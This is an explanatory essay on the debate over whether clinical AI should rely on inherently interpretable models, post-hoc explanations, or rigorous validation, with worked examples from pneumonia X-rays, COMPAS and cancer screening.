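# Does clinical AI need interpretable models, or only rigorous validation?

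## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Clinical AI is software that uses images, blood results and notes to estimate something about a patient, such as the probability of a disease or the risk of a complication. Most of these systems are trained rather than written as rules. Developers choose a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets them so that the outputs match the known answers for past patients. Deep neural networks, the usual choice for images, often have millions of parameters, and nobody, including the developers, can trace how a particular image leads to a particular output.

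Doctors, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what follows from this. Some think medical decisions should rest only on models a person can understand. Others think trust should come from testing, as it does with drugs. A third group defends using software to explain models that people can't understand, as long as nobody treats the explanations as sufficient on their own.

### One chest X-ray, three kinds of support

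A patient has a fever and a cough, and a doctor has to decide whether to treat for pneumonia. The essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* uses "findings" to mean image features that a disease directly causes. A patchy white appearance in the lungs is a finding that can indicate pneumonia, but many other conditions also produce it, so the doctor turns to software.

Suppose the software is a readable score (the numbers here are invented). It gives three points for a white patch, two for fever and one for fluid around the lung, and recommends treatment at four points or more. This patient has the patch and the fever, so the total is five. The doctor can check the sum in her head. If she recognises the patch as a scar from an old infection, she can subtract its three points. That leaves two, so the score no longer recommends treatment, and she can explain why. She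 cannot learn from the score alone whether three points is the right weight, or whether doctors who use the score treat their patients any better.

A neural network instead gives a probability of 0.87 and a heat map, which is the same X-ray with a coloured blotch over the lower right lung. *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia* shows three such pairs of X-ray and map. The doctor can check whether the blotch covers lung tissue. If it covers a metal marker at the edge of the film, she has reason to suspect a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicted the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. If it covers the white patch, she still cannot tell whether the patch drove the output. The philosopher Grote (2023) writes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that such maps tell clinicians "where to look but not what to see", and Cinà, Röber and colleagues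 (2025) make a similar point in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* about a map that highlights a kidney.

In the last version, the network outputs 0.87 with no map, but the hospital has a trial report. Researchers randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software and compared what happened to their patients. The doctor can check whether those patients resembled hers, which outcomes the researchers counted and how large the difference was, but she cannot tell from the report whether this 0.87 is a mistake. As Grote notes, good overall performance does not settle whether a model is reliable in the individual case.

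### Models and explanations

A black box is a model whose computation is too complicated for a person to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term for both. Publishing a model ends the secrecy, but a person still could not follow a deep network's computation by reading its millions of parameters.

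An inherently interpretable model is constrained in form so that a person can follow how it computes its output. The invented pneumonia score is one, and decision trees and short linear formulas are the standard examples. Rudin says no single definition of interpretability fits every field, but for data in tables she recommends sparsity, meaning few variables, because people can handle only about seven things at once. She also describes a spectrum, from models in which a person can see every interaction between variables to models with one light constraint, such as requiring the risk to rise whenever a certain measurement rises.

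A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method. Developers fit a second, simpler model to the black box's outputs rather than to the original patient data. Clinicians see the simpler model as the explanation, while the black box still makes the predictions. Many post-hoc explanations are local, meaning they concern one patient. Grote gives a hypothetical example from intensive care, in which a method called LIME might break down a high predicted risk of kidney failure as 25% advanced age, 20% high blood pressure, 15% high creatinine and so on. Global explanations describe how a variable relates to the output across all patients. A saliency map, such as the heat map in the pneumonia example, is a local explanation that highlights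 the parts of an image that most affected the output. All of these explanations can fall short on faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. The pneumonia score avoids this problem because its explanation is the same sum that the model computes.

Authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" differently, which causes some needless disputes. Babic and colleagues treat interpretable AI and explainable AI as very different things. Cinà and colleagues use "explainable AI" to cover decision trees and linear regression as well, so part of what they defend under that name is what Rudin recommends.

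The concept model, also called a concept bottleneck model, is an attempt to get readable steps out of image data. It first predicts findings that people have named, then predicts the diagnosis from those findings. In the notation of Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, *x* is the input (the pixels), *c* is a list of concepts and *y* is the label, and the model has the form

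*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)),

where *g* turns pixels into concept scores and *f* turns concept scores into a prediction. The pixels can affect the prediction only through the scores. Koh and colleagues built one on 36,369 data points from a study of knee arthritis. Their ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label was a grade of severity that radiologists assign. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that score, and *f* recomputes the grade. A later paper, *Measuring What Matters* (2026), keeps the same two-part design, with a skin lesion as its example: a separate detector estimates the probability of each concept, such as streaks in the lesion, and a "front-end model" maps the concepts to a probability of melanoma. It also caps the number of concepts a user may correct, a sensible thing to test when clinicians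 have little time.

A concept model is better described as a black box with readable scores in the middle than as a readable model throughout. In the knee model, *g* was an 18-layer neural network and *f* was a small three-layer network, so a radiologist could follow neither by hand, but she could read the ten scores that passed between them. Koh and colleagues also built a model that identifies bird species, in which *f* was a single linear layer. That kind of formula usually counts as readable, but this one connected 112 attributes to 200 species and so had 22,400 weights. The value of a concept model therefore depends on whether its scores measure the concepts they are named for. The main way they can fail to do so is concept leakage, where information about the diagnosis passes through the scores without belonging to the named concepts.

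### The steps of validation

Validation means testing a finished model on cases where the testers know, or will later learn, the right answer. It is done in stages, each meant to answer a different question.

| Step | What the testers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data (internal validation) | Set some patients aside before training, then run the model on them | Does the model work on new patients from the same source, or did training only fit the old ones? |
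| External validation | Run the unchanged model on patients from other hospitals or other years | Does its accuracy survive a change of place, equipment or population? |
| Silent running | Run the model on current patients while hiding its outputs from staff | Does it work on live data, as they arrive on a working day? |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients or clinicians by chance to care with or without the tool, then compare outcomes | Does using the tool change what happens to patients? |
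| Monitoring | Keep measuring performance after the hospital adopts the tool | Does it still work? |

Held-out data provide the weakest test because the patients share the quirks of the training set. Suppose a hospital's portable scanner leaves a mark on the film, and the hospital uses that scanner for its sickest patients. The mark then predicts pneumonia as well in the held-out patients as in the training patients. Koh and colleagues give the same warning about their own accuracy figures for concepts, since a model that relies on spurious correlations can still score well if the test set is skewed the same way. A test also depends on the diagnoses used as the correct answers. The pneumonia paper with the heat maps checks its network against what its title calls a "robust multimodal reference diagnosis", a more demanding standard than one radiologist's reading of the same film.

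Unlike the earlier steps, which test only the model, a randomised trial tests the model together with the people who use it, who may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Babic and colleagues want regulators to pay attention to how a system performs when its intended users work with it. When they wrote in 2021, most AI devices on the American market had reached it through a route that requires substantial equivalence to an existing device but usually doesn't require a clinical trial.

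A trial also doesn't make the other steps unnecessary. A drug that worked in one hospital will probably work in the next, but Grote argues that the same inference is much less reliable for a trained model, even between two hospitals in one city. He cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit Thai hospital.

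None of these steps requires anyone to understand the model. A readable model also needs them, because a formula can be easy to follow and still be wrong.

### Three positions

Rudin is the best-known advocate of using only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, both in medicine and in criminal justice. She argues that an explanation added to a black box afterwards cannot fully match the model it describes, and that interpretable models are often no less accurate. She accepts black boxes in research, for instance to find out what accuracy is attainable. Grote defends a milder version of this view. He doubts that very simple models are feasible for much of medicine and puts more hope in networks with interpretable parts, such as one that reads mammograms by imitating the way radiologists reason from earlier cases.

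The validation-first position compares AI to drugs, many of which doctors prescribed for years before anyone knew how they worked. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They call instead for rigorous internal and external validation, and caution against requiring explainability. Babic and colleagues want well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They make one large exception, for software that decides who gets a scarce dialysis machine. There they would require an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair.

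Some hold that explanation is a useful complement to validation but is not sufficient by itself. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that although post-hoc explanations only approximate what a black box computes, they can still improve a doctor's working grasp of the system, much as idealised models help scientists. It adds that human experts' explanations also often fail to match how they reached their judgements, and it calls for clinicians to be trained and systems to be monitored after sale. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between evaluation and explainability a false dichotomy. They argue that thorough evaluation should be the default, and that the need for explanation is a separate question whose answer depends on the tool.

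Rudin and Ghassemi's group agree that doctors shouldn't rely on heat maps to explain a black-box model, but they disagree about what to do instead. Rudin would replace the black box with an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation. Ghassemi and colleagues would keep the black box and rely on test results rather than explanations. Rudin's objection is one of principle, since an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box redundant. Ghassemi and colleagues object only to *current* methods, which leaves room for better ones. Hatherley and colleagues reject the premise of Rudin's objection, that an explanation is worth little if it doesn't accurately reflect the model.

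The disagreement depends on a few questions that evidence can at least partly settle: how much less accurate readable models are, how unfaithful the explanations are, and whether explanations improve or worsen doctors' decisions. It also depends on how much the software does alone. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but did not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

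### What an explanation is for

People who argue about explanations often have different users in mind. A developer looking for faults can compare maps from thousands of X-rays, notice that many highlight the same corner marker, and go back to the data. The explanations don't have to be right every time, because she tests each lead. Cinà and colleagues add that she might discard a clinically implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial. *Clinical deployment environments*, a paper on putting machine learning into health services, also counts hospitals managing risk and auditors checking systems among the users.

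A clinician checking one patient's result needs more from an explanation, because she has one map and a few minutes to decide whether to overrule the output. The objection of Ghassemi and colleagues is strongest here. Cinà and colleagues accept that it applies to images, where a single pixel has no meaning, but think it is weaker for health records. If the explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor knows what those are and can judge whether they are sensible grounds for the prediction, though she still has to assume that the explanation is faithful.

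Justifying a decision to a patient need not involve describing the computation. A doctor could say "This system found more cancers than two radiologists did in a trial of women your age" without explaining how the system works, and for many patients that would be the better answer. Grote thinks patients need roughly this sort of information, from a consent form or their doctor, and that asking them to interpret plots of variables burdens them too much. This kind of answer is less satisfactory when the patient has been refused something. A person who did not get the dialysis machine may want to know which facts about her counted, and *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper on the allocation of medical resources, argues that procedural fairness requires explainability in such cases. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would wrong her, because she might spend months improving a number that played no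 part in the decision.

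## Arguments for using only interpretable models

Rudin argues against using black-box models with post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, largely because she thinks every such explanation is at least somewhat unfaithful to the model.

### Why every added explanation is wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong." Suppose a hospital predicts kidney failure with a black box and uses a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model matched the black box completely, the hospital could use the simpler model alone. So as long as the hospital still needs the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

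An explanation model may misrepresent the black box's decisions for many patients. Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 would get an explanation that doesn't fit what the black box did, and a doctor can't tell whether her patient is one of them. Rudin concludes that the doctor can't trust the explanation and therefore can't trust the black box.

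A bad explanation doesn't by itself make the black box untrustworthy, because the doctor may have another reason to trust it, such as a good trial. The software can also run the black box and the explanation model on the same patient and warn the doctor in the 10% of cases where their answers differ. The problem is harder when the two models give the same answer for different reasons, and Rudin's argument is much stronger in those cases.

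Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple formula to explain the scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin says this doesn't follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. A formula that contains race can therefore reproduce the scores of a model that never uses it.

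Suppose the kidney model ignores age but uses the number of drugs a patient takes, which tends to rise with age. An explanation that attributes a high risk to "advanced age" could match the model's predictions for nearly every patient. But a doctor who reads it won't think to check the drug list, which might contain an error. Rudin would rather call such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since they show how outputs vary with patients' characteristics and may show nothing about how the model computes them.

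Rudin's argument has a gap. It rules out only a simple, exact explanation of a whole model that is too complicated to follow, so an explanation of a single output can still be exact. In an appendix to her paper, she describes a lending model that might contain hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. Nobody could keep the whole model in mind, but the bank can show a customer the one rule that led to the refusal, and that is an exact reason. The bank still needs the model, because the next customer may fall under a different rule.

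It is hard to get short, exact reasons out of a deep network. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that producing explanations both readable and faithful is typically NP-hard or worse, meaning that every known method can take impractically long as the problem grows. Those results concern worst cases, though. Rudin says that finding the best short list of rules is also computationally hard in general, yet her preferred software solved one real problem of that kind in under a minute. Methods for explaining deep networks might also be fast enough on some real problems.

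Researchers can at least measure how wrong an explanation is. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested LIME, the explanation method from Grote's kidney example, on an interpretable model whose most influential variables were already known. LIME misidentified roughly half of the top ten. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn Rudin's thought experiment into a test by building a predictor from the explanation alone and checking how well it reproduces the black box's outputs on new data.

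### Outside facts, second models and typing errors

Rudin also argues that, even with good explanations, a black-box model's output is hard to combine with facts that aren't in the database. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it themselves, and Rudin suspects many of them don't know this. A doctor has the same difficulty with the pneumonia network's 0.87. She may know that the patient's brother came in with pneumonia yesterday, but she can't tell how far that should move the number. With the readable score, she can see that family contact isn't on the list and judge its weight against the points for a fever. A published list of the network's inputs would show her what was missing but not how much it should count.

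Another objection is that the developers now have two models to troubleshoot. If the explanation for a patient looks absurd, they have to find out whether the fault lies in the black box or in the explanation. Rudin accepts that explanations can sometimes help with troubleshooting. She says that even an explained black box would have revealed that one network had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images.

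The last objection is about typing. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and people type them in. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73.

Short models have a real advantage in that they leave less room for data-entry errors. If each entry has a 1% chance of being mistyped, a form with 130 entries, like the one for the proprietary reoffending score COMPAS, has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error. Rudin says more cautiously that over half of such forms would contain one. With five entries the chance is about 5%. But an error on the form does not always lead to a wrong decision. Most errors among 130 entries will barely change the result, whereas one error in a five-item score can push a patient over the threshold. The objection also applies to long forms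 more than to black boxes. Rudin herself says that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it, and a network that reads an X-ray file needs no typed entries.

### Two proposed rules

Rudin floats milder rules than her paper's title suggests. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold one anyway could face something like a charge of false advertising. Rudin expects the rule to stop the sale of models that predict reoffending, and possibly of credit-scoring models. She also warns that applying it too broadly could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help.

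Rudin's weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy they gain by giving up interpretability.

I think the weaker rule would achieve more than it appears to, because the stronger one only applies if somebody has looked for an interpretable model. Building one takes computing time, specialist knowledge and often patience, and if nobody does it, the black box stays legal. The weaker rule's duty to report forces companies to try. But it also leaves the comparison to the seller, who would want the interpretable model to do worse. Rudin complains in the same paper that machine-learning researchers often tune rival methods badly so that their own look better. She hopes that fear of criticism would keep companies careful, but an outside tester with access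 to the data would be safer.

Neither rule specifies how much accuracy a hospital should give up for a model its doctors can read. Rudin says she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that requires a black box, so she hardly needs a figure, but readers who doubt her claim will want one. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, go further than her rules and want every model that supports real clinical decisions to be both interpretable by design and externally validated. They admit that simple scores may not be accurate enough on complex data, so they also accept some models in which a neural network first transforms the patient's data and a more transparent method then works on the result. A doctor could follow only the second step of such a model, which makes it harder to understand than a score she can add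 up in her head.

### When a less accurate model might help patients more

The philosopher Alex John London objects that without concrete assurance of some offsetting benefit, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) try to identify such a benefit. They point out that patients gain from a model's accuracy only through what doctors do with its output.

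Doctors may not use a model they can't understand, and then its accuracy helps nobody. That gives designers a reason to build interpretable models, even if the doctors' preference is mere prejudice. Some people also reject software's advice even after seeing it perform well. This behavior, called algorithm aversion, is more common when people see the software as opaque. And some clinicians don't rank accuracy first. In one interview study that the three philosophers cite, a participant wanted the software only to point out suspicious areas and said it didn't have to be very accurate.

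A hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose doctors alone get 80 of 100 diagnoses right, a black box gets 92 and a readable model gets 88, and doctors adopt the software's answer in a certain share of cases, regardless of whether it is correct. If they adopt the black box's answer 40% of the time, they get about 85 right. If they adopt the readable model's answer 80% of the time, they get about 86, even though that model is less accurate. But the black box leads to more correct diagnoses if doctors adopt its answer in more than about 53% of cases, which a training course might achieve.

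So the argument needs adoption rates, which the philosophers don't give. It would also support misleading explanations, because if aversion depends on whether software *seems* opaque, a reassuring but unfaithful explanation would remove it as well as a readable model would. The philosophers object to post-hoc explanations on other grounds, including that an account of how a model reached its answer doesn't show that the answer is good. That is true, but it applies to a readable score as well. They don't want to ban black boxes, and they expect that the risks may eventually fall far enough to justify using them. They reject a blanket preference for accuracy, much as London rejects a blanket preference for simplicity.

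### Grote's comparison of the remedies

Grote asks why opacity matters, given that most clinicians couldn't explain how an ultrasound machine works either. He answers that it matters when it interferes with something medicine needs. The two needs he considers are knowing whether a model will work outside the conditions of its training and having clinicians and software make good decisions together. He then judges three remedies by how well they meet these needs.

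Post-hoc explanations help developers and clinicians a little. A saliency map can expose an obvious shortcut, such as a network that detects Covid-19 from markers on the X-ray film, but it covers one image at a time and doesn't show developers how the model works as a whole. Giving clinicians several kinds of explanation might help them understand more, but Grote doubts that they could combine them all, and the extra mental load could cause mistakes.

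Reliabilism is the philosophers' version of the validation-first position. Grote credits London, a reliabilist, with insisting that tests should measure patients' outcomes, but objects that London's version leaves clinicians with little to do except defer to the model.

Grote's preferred remedy is interpretability by design, which means building networks with interpretable parts. His main example is a network, co-developed by Rudin, that judges breast masses on mammograms. Radiologists marked the edges of masses in some of the training images. The network learned typical edges from these, and it judges a new mass by comparing its edge with the typical ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, radiologists scored 0.91 and the network about 0.84. Grote found no comparison with an unconstrained network, so he can't say how much the interpretable step lowered accuracy.

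He also wonders whether it matters much if such a map is built into the network's last layers or added to a finished network. It matters somewhat for Rudin's argument, because a comparison inside the network is part of the computation and so can't misdescribe that step. But the comparison uses features from earlier layers, and nobody can interpret those features. A radiologist can see that the network treated two edges as similar, but not what made them similar.

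### A defence of approximate explanations

Joshua Hatherley has argued on both sides. He and different co-authors defended post-hoc explanation in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. They accepted Rudin's premise that these explanations are inexact, but offered evidence that doctors can benefit from them anyway.

Some of their evidence is about understanding, which they take to include being able to predict what a system will do. In one experiment they cite, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. In another study they cite, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the black box came with a saliency map than without one. The experts who saw explanations were more likely to follow the software when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

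If that result holds up, it is a serious problem for the inference from "wrong somewhere" to "not to be trusted". But it is only one study, and Hatherley and colleagues also list experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance or made people and software perform worse together. They propose reducing that risk by having doctors record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before seeing the software's advice.

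They also ask why critics hold software to a higher standard than human experts, whose stated reasons often don't match how they actually decided either. I find this less convincing than the lung study, because a doctor can ask a colleague a follow-up question, and the colleague may know something about the patient that changes both their minds.

Faithfulness matters most when someone will act on an explanation, as a footnote in their own article illustrates. A manager turns down a proposal and blames the budget, when in fact he fears for his own position. The budget may be a good reason, but he will still say no if the money turns up. Anyone who acts on the stated reason wastes the effort, as the dialysis patient would. A rough explanation may be enough for a radiologist who only wants to know whether to look again, but a patient who plans to change something because of it needs a faithful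 one.

Hatherley and colleagues suggest also justifying decisions with what Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call institutional explanations, which cover who designed the system, what they did to avoid bias, and how they worked with its users. That seems sensible, though I suspect most of the justification would then come from this information and the test results.

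Oh also defends approximate explanations, but for scientific research. He starts from other philosophers' argument that an exact explanation of a deep network would be as hard to follow as the network itself, while a simple one must contain some falsehood. He accepts the falsehood as long as researchers use the explanation to form hypotheses and then test them. A doctor who must decide within hours whether to start treatment usually can't run such tests.

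### What argument alone cannot settle

Rudin's reasoning shows that a simple explanation of a complicated model contains errors, but not how many or whether they matter to a particular doctor. It applies equally to an explanation that is wrong for one patient in 10,000 and one that is wrong for one in three.

Perfect faithfulness wouldn't settle the medical question either. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) questions whether a faithful account of a reliable model supports claims about how the world works. The same caution applies to readable models. Rudin accepts that a variable's importance in a purely predictive formula doesn't show that it causes the outcome. A doctor can fully understand such a formula and still not know whether treating a high value of one of its variables would help.

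Part of the disagreement is about values, and trials won't settle that part. Grote would rather medicine use technologies that people understand reasonably well and that behave the same way everywhere than ones that "perform miraculously well under certain conditions but can go horribly wrong". Researchers can test whether interpretable models are more stable, but a hospital that knew the answer would still have to decide how many ordinary mistakes it would accept to avoid one rare disaster.

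## Arguments for resting trust on validation

People who would base trust on testing usually begin with the history of medicine, in which doctors have often had convincing explanations for treatments that did harm. The philosopher London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", made this argument in 2019.

### London's argument from medical history

A bridge engineer can explain the thickness of each beam because she has a theory of loads and materials complete enough to predict how an unbuilt bridge will behave. People tend to expect similar explanations from medical experts. In 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout wanted medical software to meet the same standard by justifying its advice from the principles of the field. London thinks this demand is fair in engineering but unfair in medicine, because people understand the causes well in engineering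 but mostly don't in medicine.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. When London wrote, they had used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain. In a reply to London, Hatherley and colleagues list more examples from other authors, including penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy.

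Those cases show that a treatment can work without an explanation. London's other cases support his argument more strongly, because in them doctors had an explanation that misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that the theory was false. High-dose chemotherapy with a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow also had a plausible theory behind it, but it harmed women with breast cancer. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, at a time when many people expected vitamins to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements got more lung cancer and died more often than those who weren't. London adds that about nine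 in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use.

London then turns to doctors, whose patients often differ from those in trials, so they adjust for age, other illnesses and many other factors. A doctor may not be able to say what information she used, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. London compares this to a neural network inside the clinician's head that nobody can inspect. Researchers can at least run software on thousands of cases and count its mistakes.

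This history supports testing more than it supports black boxes. The surgeons' theory was about how cancer spreads, whereas the dispute over medical AI is about whether anyone can follow a model's computation. A readable pneumonia score contains no theory of pneumonia, and Rudin doesn't propose to use one untested. But the risk that a plausible account will stop people from checking does carry over, and London sees it in readable models too. He mentions a model that associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. A doctor can read that association and still not know what the negative test indicates, or whether she could do anything about it. If she treats the negative test as a cause, she is using the model for a purpose that nobody has tested. London sees a similar warning in the well-known pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk.

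### The price of a less accurate model

One argument for relying on validation is that preferring simple models can kill patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screening programme examines 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer. A black box finds 90% of the cancers (540) and a readable model finds 85% (510), so choosing the readable model means that 30 more women with cancer are wrongly told they are clear. If the readable model also wrongly flags one more healthy woman in every hundred, another 994 women have tests they don't need.

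If the two models are equally accurate, though, preferring the interpretable one causes no deaths. Rudin thinks they usually are, at least in high-stakes problems where the data have meaningful variables, and medical history cannot show that she is wrong. London objects only to a *blanket* preference for interpretable models, so he also allows for preferring them in some cases.

Nor does he ask hospitals to trust any model with a high score. His conditions are close to those for a new drug:

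- Regulators should limit each model to the specific tasks for which someone has shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and discourage other likely uses.
- Developers should test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of real hospitals, and look for the circumstances in which its accuracy breaks down.
- Before adoption, a prospective trial, which follows patients forward rather than reusing old records, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients.
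- After adoption, the hospital should keep auditing it as clinical practice changes.

Hatherley and colleagues object that accuracy alone doesn't make patients healthier, so preferring an accurate black box could be a lethal prejudice too. This is a good objection to choosing a model by accuracy alone, but it has less force against London, because the trials in his conditions would measure patient outcomes. It does expose a tension in his paper, because the famous sentence ranks models by accuracy while the conditions rank them by what happens to patients. If a trial found that patients did better when doctors used a less accurate but interpretable model, London's own conditions would favour that model.

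In a 2021 commentary, McCoy and colleagues reach a similar position by drawing on evidence-based medicine, the movement to ground treatment in systematic studies of patients. That movement has long had to decide what role to give mechanistic reasoning, which means inferring that a treatment will help from what scientists believe about the body. McCoy and colleagues see the demand for explainable AI as closely related to such reasoning. They value explanation only as a means to ends such as performance and trust, and warn against pursuing it regardless of the drawbacks. They would instead develop better empirical methods for evaluating models that are becoming harder to explain. On this view, researchers should measure whether explanations improve performance rather than dismiss them in advance.

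### Why an explanation of one patient's result is hard to use

Ghassemi and colleagues criticise explanations of individual patients' results, a narrower target than London's. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, users often can't tell whether such an explanation is sensible, so they rely on unsupported intuition.

In the pneumonia example, the heat map would show the same blotch whether the network responded to the white patch or to a texture the scanner left in the same area, so the doctor has to rely on her own suspicion to interpret it. If she already suspected pneumonia, she will probably take the blotch as confirmation.

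A developer auditing an image model can test whether it relies on a particular texture by blurring that texture in a thousand images and checking whether the outputs change. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk that Ghassemi gave in September 2020, reports that she wants explanations for work like this, to audit and monitor models. She argued that doctors need a different kind of transparency, one that tells them when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs.

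Ghassemi also described research in which medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from AI, yet it influenced their final decisions as much as advice from a person did. Doctors' scepticism about AI may therefore protect patients less than they think. In another experiment Ghassemi cited, people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when it was a black box. If that is also true of doctors, it is as much a problem for Rudin's readable models as for heat maps.

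Cinà and colleagues think that Ghassemi's group dismisses explanations of individual predictions too quickly. A doctor weighs an explanation alongside other evidence, as she would a scan that suggests an infection when the blood tests don't. The explanation is useful only if it accurately reflects how the software reached its prediction. If it does, and it indicates that the software treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, she has a reason to set the prediction aside. She can also report the problem, and the developers may discover a fault that affects other patients.

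### Ersatz understanding

Babic and colleagues say a post-hoc explanation gives a doctor "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. A doctor who sees only a score of 0.87 knows that she can't tell where it came from. If she also sees a list of reasons, she may think she understands the score, although a second model produced the list and it may have nothing to do with how the first model reached its result.

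Babic and colleagues think explanations also fail in ways that a doctor could notice. Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, so two nearly identical scans of one patient might get competing explanations. Explanations also help little in finding out who was responsible for a mistake, because modern systems often chain several black boxes together and an investigator would have to combine partial explanations of each. People can easily turn these partial explanations into a false account of what happened. As a sign of how easily this happens in health care, they point to the many medical reversals, in which doctors found that an accepted practice had never worked.

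A legal requirement to explain would have a further drawback, since developers could sell only those models that a simpler one can imitate well. The paper accepts that this would do little harm where the data consist of a few meaningful items from patients' records, because complex models don't perform much better there. It expects a real loss with images and genetic sequences. Its main example is a network that reads electrocardiograms and predicts more than 15 kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, where it argues that accuracy matters far more than understanding. *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that explainability doesn't qualify as a moral requirement, still less a legal one, partly because current methods can't guide people's actions and plans.

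Babic and colleagues offer the idea of a credence good as an alternative to explanation. A credence good is something whose quality users take on trust because they can't judge it themselves. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, but it is usually enough for them to know that the regulator approved the drug and that other experts examined it.

The authors also suggest letting people query the software directly. When a birth is expected at the edge of viability, a doctor and the parents might change the entries in a decision aid together and see how the risks and benefits of resuscitation shift. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which shows how a different input would have changed the output and which the same authors count among the post-hoc methods. But here the model itself produces the changed answer, so there is no second model that could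 misdescribe the first.

### Reliability instead of transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the validation-first position on a theory of knowledge. They first argue against transparency as a basis for trust. A hospital might use a black box, A, to classify skin lesions, and a second program, P, to display the features of a mole that led to each result. A doctor who trusts A because of P needs a reason to believe that P describes A accurately, and an appealing display doesn't give her one. They argue that P may be as opaque to her as A, so she still has to establish whether P can be trusted.

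Durán and Jongsma's argument proves less than they think. P, the model meant to explain algorithm A, may be a formula with five terms that anyone can read. The doctor lacks evidence that the formula matches A, but researchers can supply it by checking how well P reproduces A's outputs on new patients, as Selbæk and Hammer do. The argument also doesn't apply to readable models, which need no P. Durán and Jongsma offer little more against readable models than a suspicion that building them might defeat the purpose of having AI.

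Their positive proposal is computational reliabilism, the view that people may justifiably believe a system's results if the process that produces them gives trustworthy results most of the time. The example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Stated formally, the view compares two probabilities:

*P*(next results trustworthy | the process is reliable) > *P*(next results trustworthy | the earlier ones came from an unreliable process by luck).

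The inequality itself is hard to dispute. The difficulty is telling whether a program's good record comes from a reliable process or from luck, and for this the two authors borrow four indicators from work on computer simulation. The first is checking the program against known solutions and experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or only some simplification in it. The third is the record of successful and failed implementations. The fourth is expert judgement, which they give the most weight in medicine. They then add transparency as a further indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it.

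A program that is right most of the time can still be wrong often for some groups of patients. Suppose the dosing program is right for 98% of 900 patients with healthy kidneys and for 60% of 100 patients with kidney disease. It gets 942 of 1,000 doses right, and most people would call it reliable. A doctor whose patient has kidney disease should rely on the 60% figure instead, but she can only do so if someone reported the results for that group separately. For a rare combination of illnesses, there may be too few patients to do this.

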